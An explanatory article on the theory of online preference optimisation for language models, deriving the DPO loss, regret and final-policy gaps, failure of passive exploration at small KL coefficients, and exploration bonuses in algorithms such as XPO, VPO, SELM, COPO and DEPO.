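# Regret bounds for online preference optimisation with exploration bonuses and general function classes

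## What is online preference optimisation, and what does regret measure?

Online preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses it generates during training. The model answers a prompt twice, a person or another model picks the better answer, and the training algorithm makes answers like the preferred one more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. In offline training, developers collect all the comparisons beforehand, often comparisons of text from a different model. Both are forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually comes after a model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers.

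Theoretical work on online preference optimisation studies how many comparisons the procedure needs before the model is close to the best one attainable, and how much performance it loses along the way. Regret measures that loss. To define regret, we need a model of the annotator, an objective for the policy, and the policy that is best under that objective.

### One round of training

A policy π assigns each prompt x a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y, so a language model is a policy. Training begins from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning. Round t then runs as follows, with π_t as the current policy.

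1. A prompt x arrives at random from a fixed distribution.
2. The algorithm samples two responses to it.
3. An annotator marks one of them as preferred. Call it y⁺ and the other y⁻.
4. The algorithm adds the labelled pair to its data and computes the next policy, π_{t+1}.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) illustrate the loop in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* with a request for places to visit in Paris. One sampled response recommends Notre-Dame, and the other advises the traveller to skip Paris for the countryside. A larger language model, acting as the annotator, chooses between them, and its choice is the training signal.

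Algorithms differ in where the two responses come from. Guo and colleagues draw both from the current policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, and Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, draw one from the current policy and one from the reference. Algorithms also differ in step 4. Xie and colleagues analyse a version that refits the policy to every pair collected so far, and they assume that it finds the exact minimum. Guo and colleagues take a single gradient step on the newest batch of 128. Rounds are much less frequent with human annotators. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, describe developers who deploy a new model and collect new labels about once a week.

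### From rewards to labels

Annotators are inconsistent, so the theory treats a label as a biased coin toss. The usual model of the bias comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assigns each response a hidden numerical reward r(x, y) and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

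The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each response an even chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so no number of labels is enough to determine the absolute level of the reward. Doubling all the rewards, however, would make the labels more consistent, so a difference of 1 has a definite meaning.

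### The objective and the policy that maximises it

A policy that simply maximised reward would put all its probability on one response per prompt. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward for safety, which a model can maximise by declining to answer anything. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

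The expectation is over random prompts and responses from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that the reference rarely produces. β > 0 sets the penalty's strength.

This objective has an exact solution, and nearly everything later rests on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation, though the result is older. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Pulling −β out of the expectation gives

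J(π) = −β · E[ log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ].

The denominator looks like a probability distribution except that it need not sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, makes it one. With the prompt restored, that distribution is

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

and the objective for the prompt becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆).

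Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π⋆ is the unique optimum and β log Z is the best attainable value. Any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π⋆), averaged over prompts.

### From the optimal policy to the DPO loss

Taking logarithms in the formula for π⋆ and solving for the reward gives

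r(x, y) = β log( π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The reward of a response equals β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this identity.

Older RLHF pipelines work in two stages. They fit a reward model to the comparisons by minimising the log loss, −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), summed over the labelled pairs; this is the negative log-probability of the labels under the Bradley-Terry model. Then they train a policy against the fitted reward by reinforcement learning. DPO replaces each reward in the loss with the right-hand side of the identity, writing a trainable policy π in place of π⋆. The term β log Z(x) occurs in both rewards and cancels, which leaves

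DPO loss = −Σ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ).

The cancellation makes the method practical, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. The loss then needs only the probabilities that the two models give to the two responses. The change of variables also doesn't rule out any reward function. Rafailov and colleagues show that, if the reference gives every response some probability, each reward function corresponds to exactly one policy, where reward functions that differ only by a shift that depends on the prompt count as the same.

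Online DPO minimises the DPO loss in step 4 of each round, using responses sampled from the current policy. It returns the optimal policy for the reward that best fits the labels so far. That reward estimate can be badly wrong about responses that no annotator has yet compared.

### Regret and the final policy

The regret after T rounds adds up the shortfalls of the policies used along the way:

Reg(T) = [ J(π⋆) − J(π_1) ] + … + [ J(π⋆) − J(π_T) ].

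Every bracketed term is zero or positive. J here uses the true reward, which the algorithm cannot access, so nobody can compute the regret from a training run. A regret bound is a theorem that the regret stays below some function of T, usually with probability at least 1 − δ for a chosen small δ. A policy that never improves has regret proportional to T, so a bound is informative only if it grows more slowly than T.

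The regret sum counts one policy per round, even though annotators see two responses. Xiong and colleagues make this asymmetry explicit by separating a main policy, whose shortfall counts, from a second sampler used only to make the comparison informative. The second sampler can produce poor text without increasing regret, so regret in this literature is a poor proxy for the average quality of what annotators read.

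Developers mostly care about the model they have at the end. Its shortfall, J(π⋆) − J(π̂) for the chosen policy π̂, is the final-policy gap. A regret bound limits this gap because the T policies have an average gap of Reg(T)/T, so the best of them has a gap of at most Reg(T)/T. Finding that policy requires comparing the candidates, and Xie and colleagues suggest using validation data. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the choice by using a policy that picks one of the T at random each time it answers, and its gap is also no more than the average. A small final-policy gap does not imply low regret, because an algorithm could run useless policies for its first half-million rounds and still finish with an excellent one.

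Each round uses one label, so dividing the regret by T also shows how many labels are enough to bring the average gap down to a target ε. If the regret is at most C√T, the average gap is at most C/√T, and about C²/ε² labels are enough. If the regret is at most C log T, the average gap is at most C log T / T, and about C/ε labels are enough, times a logarithmic factor. With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, the first rate gives 10,000 labels and the second about 650. Halving ε to 0.005 raises these to 40,000 and about 1,460.

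Published results differ in the same way. Zhao and colleagues list the algorithms of Xiong and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues at order 1/ε², and their own at order 1/ε, though theirs learns from numerical rewards instead of comparisons. But the constant C is never 1, because it includes the size of the class of policies or rewards being searched and, in some theorems, a factor exponential in 1/β. A log T bound with a very large constant can therefore be the weaker guarantee at any practical number of labels.

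### Why small β matters

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Wu and colleagues show that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio of π⋆(y|x) to π_ref(y|x) lies between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). At β = 1, no response can become more than about 2.7 times as probable as it was under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 times, which a response of 100 tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) reaches if each token becomes only 10.5% more probable.

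When β is small, training can therefore turn a rare response into the usual one, and Xie and colleagues focus on this case. Practitioners also tend to use small values. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and Guo and colleagues use 0.1 for online DPO. The comparison is loose because how far training can move the policy depends on the reward range divided by β, and rewards in real preference data may span a range greater than 1.

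Many papers write the penalty in terms of the inverse, η = 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty. These include Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wu and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues use η for the coefficient that is β here, so a large η in their formulas means a strong penalty. Below, β is always the strength of the penalty and η is its inverse.

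### An example with two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers A to B in 73% of comparisons. The reference policy produces A with probability 0.01. Its penalty is zero, so its value J(π_ref) is 0.01 for every β. The normalising sum is Z = 0.01 · exp(1/β) + 0.99.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
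|---|---|---|
| Z | 1.017 | 221.3 |
| Probability of A under the optimal policy | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| Best attainable value, β log Z | 0.017 | 0.540 |
| Value of the reference policy | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Shortfall of the reference, per round | 0.007 | 0.530 |
| Regret of staying at the reference for 1,000 rounds | 7 | 530 |

With the strong penalty, even perfect knowledge of the rewards would barely change the model, and ignoring the labels loses almost no value. With the weak penalty, the optimal policy nearly always answers A. Its KL divergence from the reference is 4.56, and subtracting a tenth of that from its expected reward of 0.996 gives a value of 0.540.

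The same numbers satisfy the identity behind DPO. At β = 0.1, β log( π⋆/π_ref ) is 0.46 for A and −0.54 for B, and these differ by exactly 1, the true difference in reward. Recovering that difference from labels requires comparisons of A with B. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, about 20 of the 1,000 pairs will contain one of each. In the remaining 980 or so, the two responses are identical, so the label carries no information.

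## Why can sampling from the current model fail to find better responses?

In the last example, the reference policy produced A once in a hundred answers, so about 20 of 1,000 pairs compared A with B. If A is rarer, these informative pairs are rarer too, and a training run of realistic length may contain none. Online DPO cannot speed up the search for A, because it samples from the current policy and adds nothing to favour responses whose value is still uncertain. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration and prove that it can take time exponential in 1/β to find a better response.

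Proposition 2.1 applies to every β below (log 2)/8, or about 0.087. For each such β, there is a problem with a single prompt, two responses and a suitably chosen reference policy on which online DPO can fail. On this problem, for any T up to ½ · exp(1/(8β)), with constant probability every policy that online DPO produces in T rounds has a value at least 1/8 below the optimum.

### The construction

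Response A has reward 1 and response B has reward 1/2. The reference policy produces A with probability p = exp(−1/(8β)) and B otherwise. The learner's policy class contains only the reference and the optimal policy π⋆, so the statistical problem is about as easy as it could be.

The value of p makes A rare enough for sampling to miss, but not so rare that the KL penalty for switching to it outweighs the gain in reward. A policy that always answers A has a KL divergence of log(1/p) = 1/(8β) from the reference. Its penalty is β times that, which is 1/8 for every β, so its value is 7/8. The reference has value 1/2 + p/2. Within the permitted range of β, p is below 0.24, so the reference falls short of the always-A policy by more than 1/4, and by nearly 3/8 when β is small, which makes the proposition's figure of 1/8 conservative.

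### The proof

Training starts at the reference policy. With probability (1 − p)², both sampled responses are B, and the annotator compares B with itself. The two log-ratios in the DPO loss then cancel, so the pair adds −log σ(0) = log 2 to the loss of either candidate policy. The candidates tie, and in the proof, the algorithm keeps the reference. The policy therefore stays the same until A is sampled.

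The probability that A is never sampled in T rounds is (1 − p)^(2T). At T = 1/(2p), which is the proposition's ½ · exp(1/(8β)), this equals (1 − p)^(1/p). For p below 0.24, this is between 0.31 and 0.37, so about one run in three makes no progress in that time.

| β | Reference probability of A | Rounds covered by the proposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 in a million | about 134,000 |
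| 0.005 | 1.4 in 100 billion | about 36 billion |

At β = 0.01 the regret of such a run reaches about 50,000, even though the missing information would take few labels to collect. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers A to B 62% of the time, and about 200 labels on that comparison would be enough to choose π⋆ over the reference with more than 95% probability.

The proof depends on how the algorithm breaks a tie, and an algorithm that broke it in favour of π⋆ would succeed in the second round. But ordinary training behaves as the proof assumes. A pair of identical responses has zero gradient, so a model that starts at the reference stays there. An exploration bonus breaks such ties differently, but it can fail. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which a bonus steers sampling badly and the learner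 misses the best response for about exp(R_max/β) rounds, where R_max is the reward range.

### Why fresh samples do not help

On-policy sampling fails in Xie and colleagues' example because the current policy is still the reference policy, so its samples have the same distribution as the offline data. The policy changes only after response A is labelled, and A can't be labelled until the policy produces it. Xie and colleagues point out that this differs from a common explanation for the weakness of offline DPO, which is that its data do not come from the model being trained.

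Offline DPO, given T pairs from the reference policy, therefore fails with the same probability. Iterative DPO, which labels a large batch from each policy and updates less often, also fails with this probability because its first batch comes from the reference policy. Drawing the second response from the reference policy instead of the current policy makes no difference while the two policies are the same. A separate reward model wouldn't help, since it would learn from the same uninformative labels.

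With more than two responses, the policy can change during training and still miss the best one. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) reports a simulation with 1,000 possible responses, in which the best response has a low probability under the reference policy. Training ran for 5,000 iterations with 32 preference pairs per iteration. DPO put nearly all its probability on an inferior response and never sampled the best one, while three variants with an exploration bonus found it. The simulation was designed to show this effect, so it doesn't indicate how often it occurs in practice.

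### Small β and poor coverage

The failure requires both a small β and a reference policy that rarely produces the good response. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) restates it in terms of both conditions. Up to constants, online DPO can need as many labels as the smaller of exp(R_max/β) and the largest ratio π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). In the example at β = 0.01, the ratio for A is about 268,000.

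If we keep β = 0.01 but let the reference produce A 1% of the time, A appears after about 50 rounds on average. If we instead keep A's probability at 3.7 in a million but raise β to 1, staying at the reference loses very little value, as in the earlier example with β = 1. Here the loss is less than a millionth of a unit per round. Greedy sampling also has good guarantees at large β, as a later section explains.

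The usual default of β = 0.1 is just outside the proposition's range, but larger rewards can cause the same difficulty at that value. Rewards of 10 and 5 with β = 0.1 are as hard as rewards of 1 and 1/2 with β = 0.01.

For a language model, p is harder to estimate. A 100-token response whose tokens each have a typical probability of 88% has a probability of 3.7 in a million, so almost any particular long response is rarer than A. The relevant figure is the combined probability of all responses that are about as good, which is hard to measure. A language model also generalises from the responses it has seen, which the two-response example rules out.

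In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues tested the effect of generalisation in a simulation with 100 responses whose rewards were a linear function of 16 features. The labels compared only 50 of the responses and left out the best one, but DPO still raised its probability. In a second simulation the responses shared no features, and DPO still moved probability towards the unlabelled ones, without any information about their quality. Missing coverage is therefore less serious when labelled responses give information about unlabelled ones, and the two-response example is a worst case in this respect.

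### How much coverage offline and online methods need

Coverage describes how well the reference policy represents the responses that another policy would give. A common measure is the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Song and colleagues use it to compare offline DPO with the older two-stage pipeline, which they call online because it samples from the current policy during training. This is a narrower meaning of "online" than the one used so far, because the fitted reward model scores those samples and annotators provide no new labels.

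The guarantees for both methods come from the same argument. Let r̂ be the learned reward (for DPO, the reward implied by the policy) and π̂ the policy that is optimal for it. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π⋆ under r̂, its true shortfall J(π⋆) − J(π̂) is at most r̂'s average error on the reward difference between a response from π⋆ and one from π̂. The labels control this error only for pairs drawn from the reference, where its root-mean-square value is e. If neither policy gives any response more than C times its reference probability, any pair with one response from each policy is at most C² times as likely as it is under the reference. The mean squared error on these pairs is then at most C²e², so the shortfall is at most C · e.

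The two methods differ in the policies for which C must bound the ratio. DPO might return any policy that fits the labels, so Song and colleagues require the bound to hold for every policy, which they call global coverage. A reference satisfies this condition if it gives every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. For the two-stage pipeline, they assume that the learned reward lies between −R′ and R′, as it does when developers clip or normalise it. The resulting policy then has a KL divergence of at most 2R′/β from the reference, so C has to bound the ratio only for policies within that limit, a condition called local coverage.

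Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail without global coverage, using an example with three responses, the third of which the reference never produces. If a policy's rewards for the first two are both too low by a small amount e, it gives each of them exp(−e/β) times its optimal probability and puts the rest on the third. With β = 0.1 and e = 0.01, the third response makes up 9.5% of all answers. The KL divergence is then infinite, so the policy's value is minus infinity. But the difference between the first two rewards is still correct, so the DPO loss on the labelled pairs is the same as for π⋆. The two-stage pipeline avoids this policy because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, where the third response would appear.

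The infinite loss arises only when the reference probability is exactly zero, and a softmax model does not assign zero probabilities. It is also uncertain whether training would select the bad policy over others that fit equally well, a doubt that Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) raise in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. They add that even global coverage is not enough if the policy class cannot represent the true reward.

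In one example, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference is uniform, so C is only 3. The policies have one parameter, θ, and give the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. If nearly all the labels compare the first response with the third, DPO raises the probability of the first, which lowers the probability of the second, the best response. At β = 10, the expected reward drops from 1 to about 0.97, even with unlimited labels. This doesn't contradict the bound of C · e, because no policy in the class makes e small.

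Not every offline method needs global coverage either. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the logarithm in the DPO loss with a function that penalises large probability ratios more heavily. The resulting method needs the reference to cover only the policy it is meant to match. This keeps the method from favouring responses that the data barely cover, but it can't discover a good response that is missing from the data. In Xie and colleagues' example, the reference covers π⋆ itself badly, so this method would also need a very large number of labels.

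Local coverage also becomes harder to satisfy as β shrinks, because the permitted distance 2R′/β grows. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.01, it is 200. The policy that always answers A is only 12.5 away from the reference, but its ratio is 268,000, so C must be at least that large. The two-stage pipeline's failure in the two-response example therefore does not contradict the advantage that Song and colleagues prove for it.

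New labels on the current policy's responses also help, provided that the first batch is informative. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses online DPO with a fresh batch of labels in each round, for softmax policies whose logits are linear in known features. Its coverage constant C compares how much the features vary under the optimal policy π⋆ and under the sampling policy. If each batch is larger than roughly C, the first update moves the policy closer to π⋆, so the new policy covers π⋆ better and the next batch is more informative. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per round.

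Any method restricted to pairs from the reference needs on the order of C/τ² labels in the worst case to estimate the policy's parameters to within an error τ. Online DPO needs about the larger of R²/τ² and C · log(R/τ), where R limits the size of the parameters. With C = 22,000, R = 10 and τ = 0.1, and leaving out constants and factors for the number of features, the offline method needs 2.2 million labels and online DPO needs about 100,000. Both figures depend on C, which can be exponential in R. Kim and colleagues regard this initial need for labels as inevitable when the first samples come from the reference, citing a result by Xie and colleagues.

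## What is an exploration bonus, and how does it enter the preference loss?

An exploration bonus is a term in the training loss or the reward estimate that favours responses whose value is still uncertain. In the two-response example, the reference policy and the optimal policy are tied, and a bonus breaks the tie towards the optimal policy, which would try A.

Most bonuses follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, in which the learner acts on whichever model predicts the highest reward among those consistent with the data. Xie and colleagues give the usual justification, which is that the learner earns a high reward if the optimistic model is right and collects data that correct the model if it is wrong. That correction requires labels that reveal the error, and some of the algorithms below fail because they don't collect them.

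Global optimism acts on whole reward functions, favouring those under which some policy could achieve a high value. Pointwise bonuses instead add an uncertainty width to the estimated reward of each response or pair.

### From the optimal value to a log-probability

For a candidate reward r, let J⋆(r) be the highest objective value that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. Global optimism chooses the r that minimises

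log loss of r on the labels − w · J⋆(r),

where w > 0 is a weight. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, turn this into a loss on the policy. They first have to remove an ambiguity. Adding 10 to the reward of every response raises J⋆(r) by 10 and leaves the log loss unchanged, so the expression above has no minimum. They therefore fix the level of the reward by requiring its average over responses from a chosen comparison policy ν to be zero. Any other constant would do, as Cen and colleagues note in the 2025 version of the paper.

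Let π_r be the optimal policy for r. Average both sides of the DPO identity, r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x), over prompts and over responses from ν. The left side becomes zero, and the last term, the best attainable value for each prompt, becomes J⋆(r). Rearranging gives

J⋆(r) = −β · E_ν[ log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

The reference probabilities are the same for every candidate, so they don't affect the choice. Replace the expectation with an average over t responses ỹ_1, …, ỹ_t sampled from ν, and write α for wβ/t. The policy to choose is then the one that minimises

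DPO loss + α · Σ log π(ỹ_i | x_i).

The coefficient α sets the strength of the optimism. Some papers attach the letter to J⋆ instead; here it always multiplies this sum.

### Why lowering those probabilities is optimistic

The added term lowers the loss when the policy gives less probability to responses from ν. Such a policy is optimal only for a reward under which other responses are much better than those from ν. The DPO loss limits this shift in probability because it penalises any reward that contradicts the labels, so the probability moves to responses that the labels have not shown to be worse.

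In the two-response example at β = 0.01, suppose the first pair is B and B, so the two candidates have the same preference loss. The log-probability of B is almost zero under the reference and about −37.5 under π⋆, so any positive α selects π⋆. The next sample from π⋆ is almost certainly A, and comparing it with a B from the reference gives an informative label.

A large α would do harm, though. Suppose A and B were equally good, so the reference was already optimal. Each comparison of A with B would then raise the DPO loss of π⋆ relative to the reference by 0.031 on average, while each new B from the reference would lower π⋆'s total loss by 37.5α. If α exceeded about 0.0008, the learner would keep choosing π⋆ no matter how many labels it collected. In Xie and colleagues' theorem, α shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the labels eventually outweigh the bonus.

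This calculation assumes that the algorithm finds the exact minimum. Gradient descent from the reference would barely move. For a softmax policy over A and B, the derivative of log π(B) with respect to the difference in logits (the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities) is equal in magnitude to A's probability, 3.7 in a million. More generally, the average of log π over samples from the reference is highest when π is the reference, so the expected gradient of the bonus there is zero. Sampling noise or informative labels have to move the policy before the bonus has an effect. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus makes the loss non-convex and expect minimisation to become harder as β shrinks.

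### XPO, VPO and SELM

Three groups independently proposed this kind of loss in May 2024. Xie and colleagues call their algorithm XPO, and Cen and colleagues call theirs VPO. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes SELM. The algorithms differ mainly in the responses they compare.

| | Responses compared | Bonus lowers the probability of | What the paper proves |
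|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | One from the current policy, one from the reference | The responses from the reference | A final-policy gap of order 1/√T for general policy classes |
| VPO | Two from the current policy | Responses from a fixed policy ν | Regret of order √T for linear rewards |
| SELM | The best and worst of one new response and two stored ones | Responses from the latest model | Regret of order √T for a variant closer to XPO |

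XPO uses the loss derived above with the reference policy as ν. For ỹ_i, the bonus reuses the reference responses that the annotator has compared with the current policy's, though any other fixed policy could supply ỹ_i. Xie and colleagues warn against drawing both responses from the current policy, because the learner can then fail to explore at small β even if the reference has good coverage. A later section derives their bound, which has no explicit factor exponential in 1/β.

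VPO does draw both responses from the current policy. Its update minimises

DPO loss + wβ · E_ν[ log π(y|x) ],

with w fixed throughout the run. The theorem assumes that the reward is a linear function of d known features, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and a parameter vector of length at most C. Cen and colleagues then bound the regret by exp(2C + C/β) · √(κdT), up to constants and logarithmic factors, where κ is the largest ratio of ν(y|x) to π_ref(y|x). With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 160,000. Even with κ = d = 1, the bound on the average gap stays above 1 for the first 26 billion rounds. At small β, this theorem therefore doesn't show that VPO improves on passive exploration.

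SELM's derivation measures each reward relative to that of a response from the reference, which has the same effect as choosing the reference for ν. Its practical loss is the DPO loss plus α times the log-probability of the sampled responses, but it collects data differently. Each prompt comes with two stored responses. The latest model adds a third, a ranking model orders them, and the best and worst form the training pair, which may therefore exclude the latest model's response. After each iteration, the trained model becomes the new reference, so the bonus pushes the model away from the previous iteration's model instead of the original one.

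Zhang and colleagues prove their bound for a variant without these features, following Xie and colleagues' proof. The bound contains the factor exp(L), where L is the largest absolute value of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy class. For the optimal policy, this logarithm can be as large as R_max/β, so the bound as stated can also be exponential in 1/β.

### How the choice of comparisons can defeat the bonus

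The exponential factor in VPO's bound comes at least partly from the algorithm itself. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* constructs a problem with three responses, one with reward 1 and two with reward 0, and a uniform reference. The comparison policy ν gives the best response more than half its probability. With probability 4/9, the first pair does not include the best response. The data then contain no information about it, and the bonus favours rewards that make the other two much better than responses from ν. The most optimistic reward function therefore gives the best response 0 and at least one of the others R_max.

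The next policy gives the best response a probability below exp(−R_max/β). VPO draws both responses from this policy, so it keeps collecting labels that compare the two poor responses, and these never correct the mistake. If R_max/β is at least 3, then with probability at least 16% the policy stays at least 1/2 below the optimum for ½ · exp(R_max/β) rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds when R_max = 1 and β = 0.1.

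Drawing one response from ν, as XPO does with the reference, avoids this failure but allows another. Suppose the reference nearly always gives a response with reward 0, while two rare responses have rewards R_max and R_max − 2. Either rare response beats the common one in almost every comparison, so the labels hardly show which rare response is better. If the reference gives each of them a probability of 1/κ, this uncertainty can last for as many rounds as the smaller of κ and ½ · exp(R_max). The paper proves a gap of at least 0.01 with probability at least 1/64, for β up to 1 and κ up to exp(R_max/β). Even when β = 1, the delay can be exponential in the reward range, and XPO's bound also contains such a factor.

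To remedy this, the paper uses the latest policy as ν and compares its responses with those of the previous policy. As the policy improves, the comparisons become closer. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and a reference that is not too badly aligned with human preferences, the regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with other factors polynomial in the number of responses and the reward range. The exponent is 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1, both above the usual 0.5. The paper conjectures that a slower rate is unavoidable when the exponential factors are removed.

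### Does the bonus pull the policy back to the reference?

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* argues that existing formulations of the bonus push the policy towards responses that the reference policy already gives often, which would be the opposite of exploration.

For the KL penalty, the paper's proof shows something weaker. It adds J⋆(r) to the reward fit without fixing the level of the reward, then substitutes r = β log(π/π_ref). The best attainable value becomes β log Σ π(y|x) = β log 1 = 0 for every policy. Since the bonus is constant, it has no effect, and the learner behaves like online DPO. The algebra is correct, but the result depends on the ambiguity in the reward's level, which Cen and colleagues removed. For each policy, the substitution selects the version of the reward whose optimal value is zero.

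When the reference policy's average reward is fixed at zero, the bonus is no longer constant, because J⋆(r) equals β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r), which is zero when π_r is the reference and positive otherwise. Favouring rewards with a high optimal value therefore can't by itself favour the reference. The same is true for any other divergence penalty that is zero at the reference, since staying at the reference still has value zero, so the optimal value is at least zero and is higher whenever another policy does better under r.

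The pull towards the reference does appear when the level of the reward is left free and the usual divergence is replaced by KL(π_ref ‖ π), which reverses the arguments. The paper's substitution then gives a bonus equal to the average of log(π/π_ref) over reference responses, which is highest at the reference. The paper also claims this effect for the Pearson χ² divergence, but there the bonus is the average of (π/π_ref)² − 1, which is lowest at the reference. For example, if the reference gives two responses equal probability, a policy that always gives the first raises this bonus from 0 to 1.

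The criticism therefore does not apply to the loss that XPO uses. Xie and colleagues start from the DPO identity, in which r(x, y) − β log( π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) equals the optimal value for the prompt. They replace π⋆ with a candidate policy and evaluate the expression on responses from the reference policy. The true rewards of those responses do not depend on the candidate, so the expression gives a higher value when the candidate assigns them a lower log-probability. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* itself classifies the implemented bonuses of XPO and SELM as optimistic under its definition.

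Its objection to VPO's implementation, which uses rejected responses instead of samples from ν, is partly right. Adding a constant to the reward can make the average reward of any fixed set of responses zero. But VPO's theorem requires a comparison policy that does not depend on the algorithm, and the rejected responses depend on what the algorithm samples.

The paper defines a bonus as optimistic if it more strongly encourages responses that past policies rarely sampled, but then uses the reference policy in place of those past policies. A response that is rare under the reference policy therefore counts as uncertain even after 1,000 labels. The log-probability bonus doesn't measure uncertainty either, and relies on the DPO loss to counteract it as labels accumulate.

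### Uncertainty widths from past comparisons

Pointwise bonuses do measure how much the labels have revealed. The standard calculation assumes a linear reward, r(x, y) = ⟨θ⋆, φ(x, y)⟩, with a known vector φ of d features and an unknown parameter vector θ⋆. A label on the pair (y, y′) then depends only on ⟨θ⋆, ψ⟩, where ψ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). The past comparisons enter through the matrix

V = λI + Σ ψ_i ψ_iᵀ,

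where the small constant λ > 0 makes V invertible.

Let θ̂ be the parameter vector that minimises the log loss and Δ = θ⋆ − θ̂ its error. Each comparison gives information about θ⋆ only in the direction ψ_i, so the error is small in directions with many comparisons. Formally, ΔᵀVΔ is at most B² with high probability, for a radius B that depends on d, the reward range and the confidence level. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the error on any pair:

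|⟨Δ, ψ⟩| = |⟨V^(1/2)Δ, V^(−1/2)ψ⟩| ≤ B · √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ).

The right-hand side is the width. If ψ has length 1, n earlier comparisons had the same ψ, and all others were perpendicular to it, the width is B/√(λ + n), so quadrupling n roughly halves it. Adding the width to the estimated reward difference gives the highest value consistent with the data.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-Based Exploration*, add a width of this kind to the policy's estimated value. For linear rewards, they state a regret bound of order d√T, times a factor exponential in the length of the parameter vector. Their practical algorithm, COPO, replaces the width with a count. It minimises

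DPO loss − α · E_π[ 1 / √( N(x, y) + λ ) ],

where N(x, y) is the number of times the response has appeared in the data. The count comes from the special case in which every prompt and response has its own separate feature.

A long text almost never appears twice, so COPO estimates N with a small neural network. Each time a response appears, the algorithm flips several fair coins, each scored +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict the results from the language model's internal representation of the text. After n appearances, the best prediction for each coin is the average of its n flips, and the expected square of that average is 1/n. Similar texts have similar representations, so a new text that resembles many earlier ones also gets a low bonus.

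Counting how often each response appears can miss uncertainty about how responses compare. Suppose annotators have compared the first response with the second 1,000 times, and the third with the fourth 1,000 times. Every response has a count of 1,000 and a bonus of about 0.03, but the labels don't show whether the first is better than the third. With separate features and λ = 1, the width for that pair has fallen only from 1.41B to 1.00B.

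*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the pair width instead. Its algorithm, DEPO, takes its features from the hidden states of a frozen language model. The bonus is the average of σ(βm + b), where m is the difference in log(π/π_ref) between a response from the policy and one from a second sampler, and b is the width of the pair. This average is an optimistic estimate of how often the policy's response would win.

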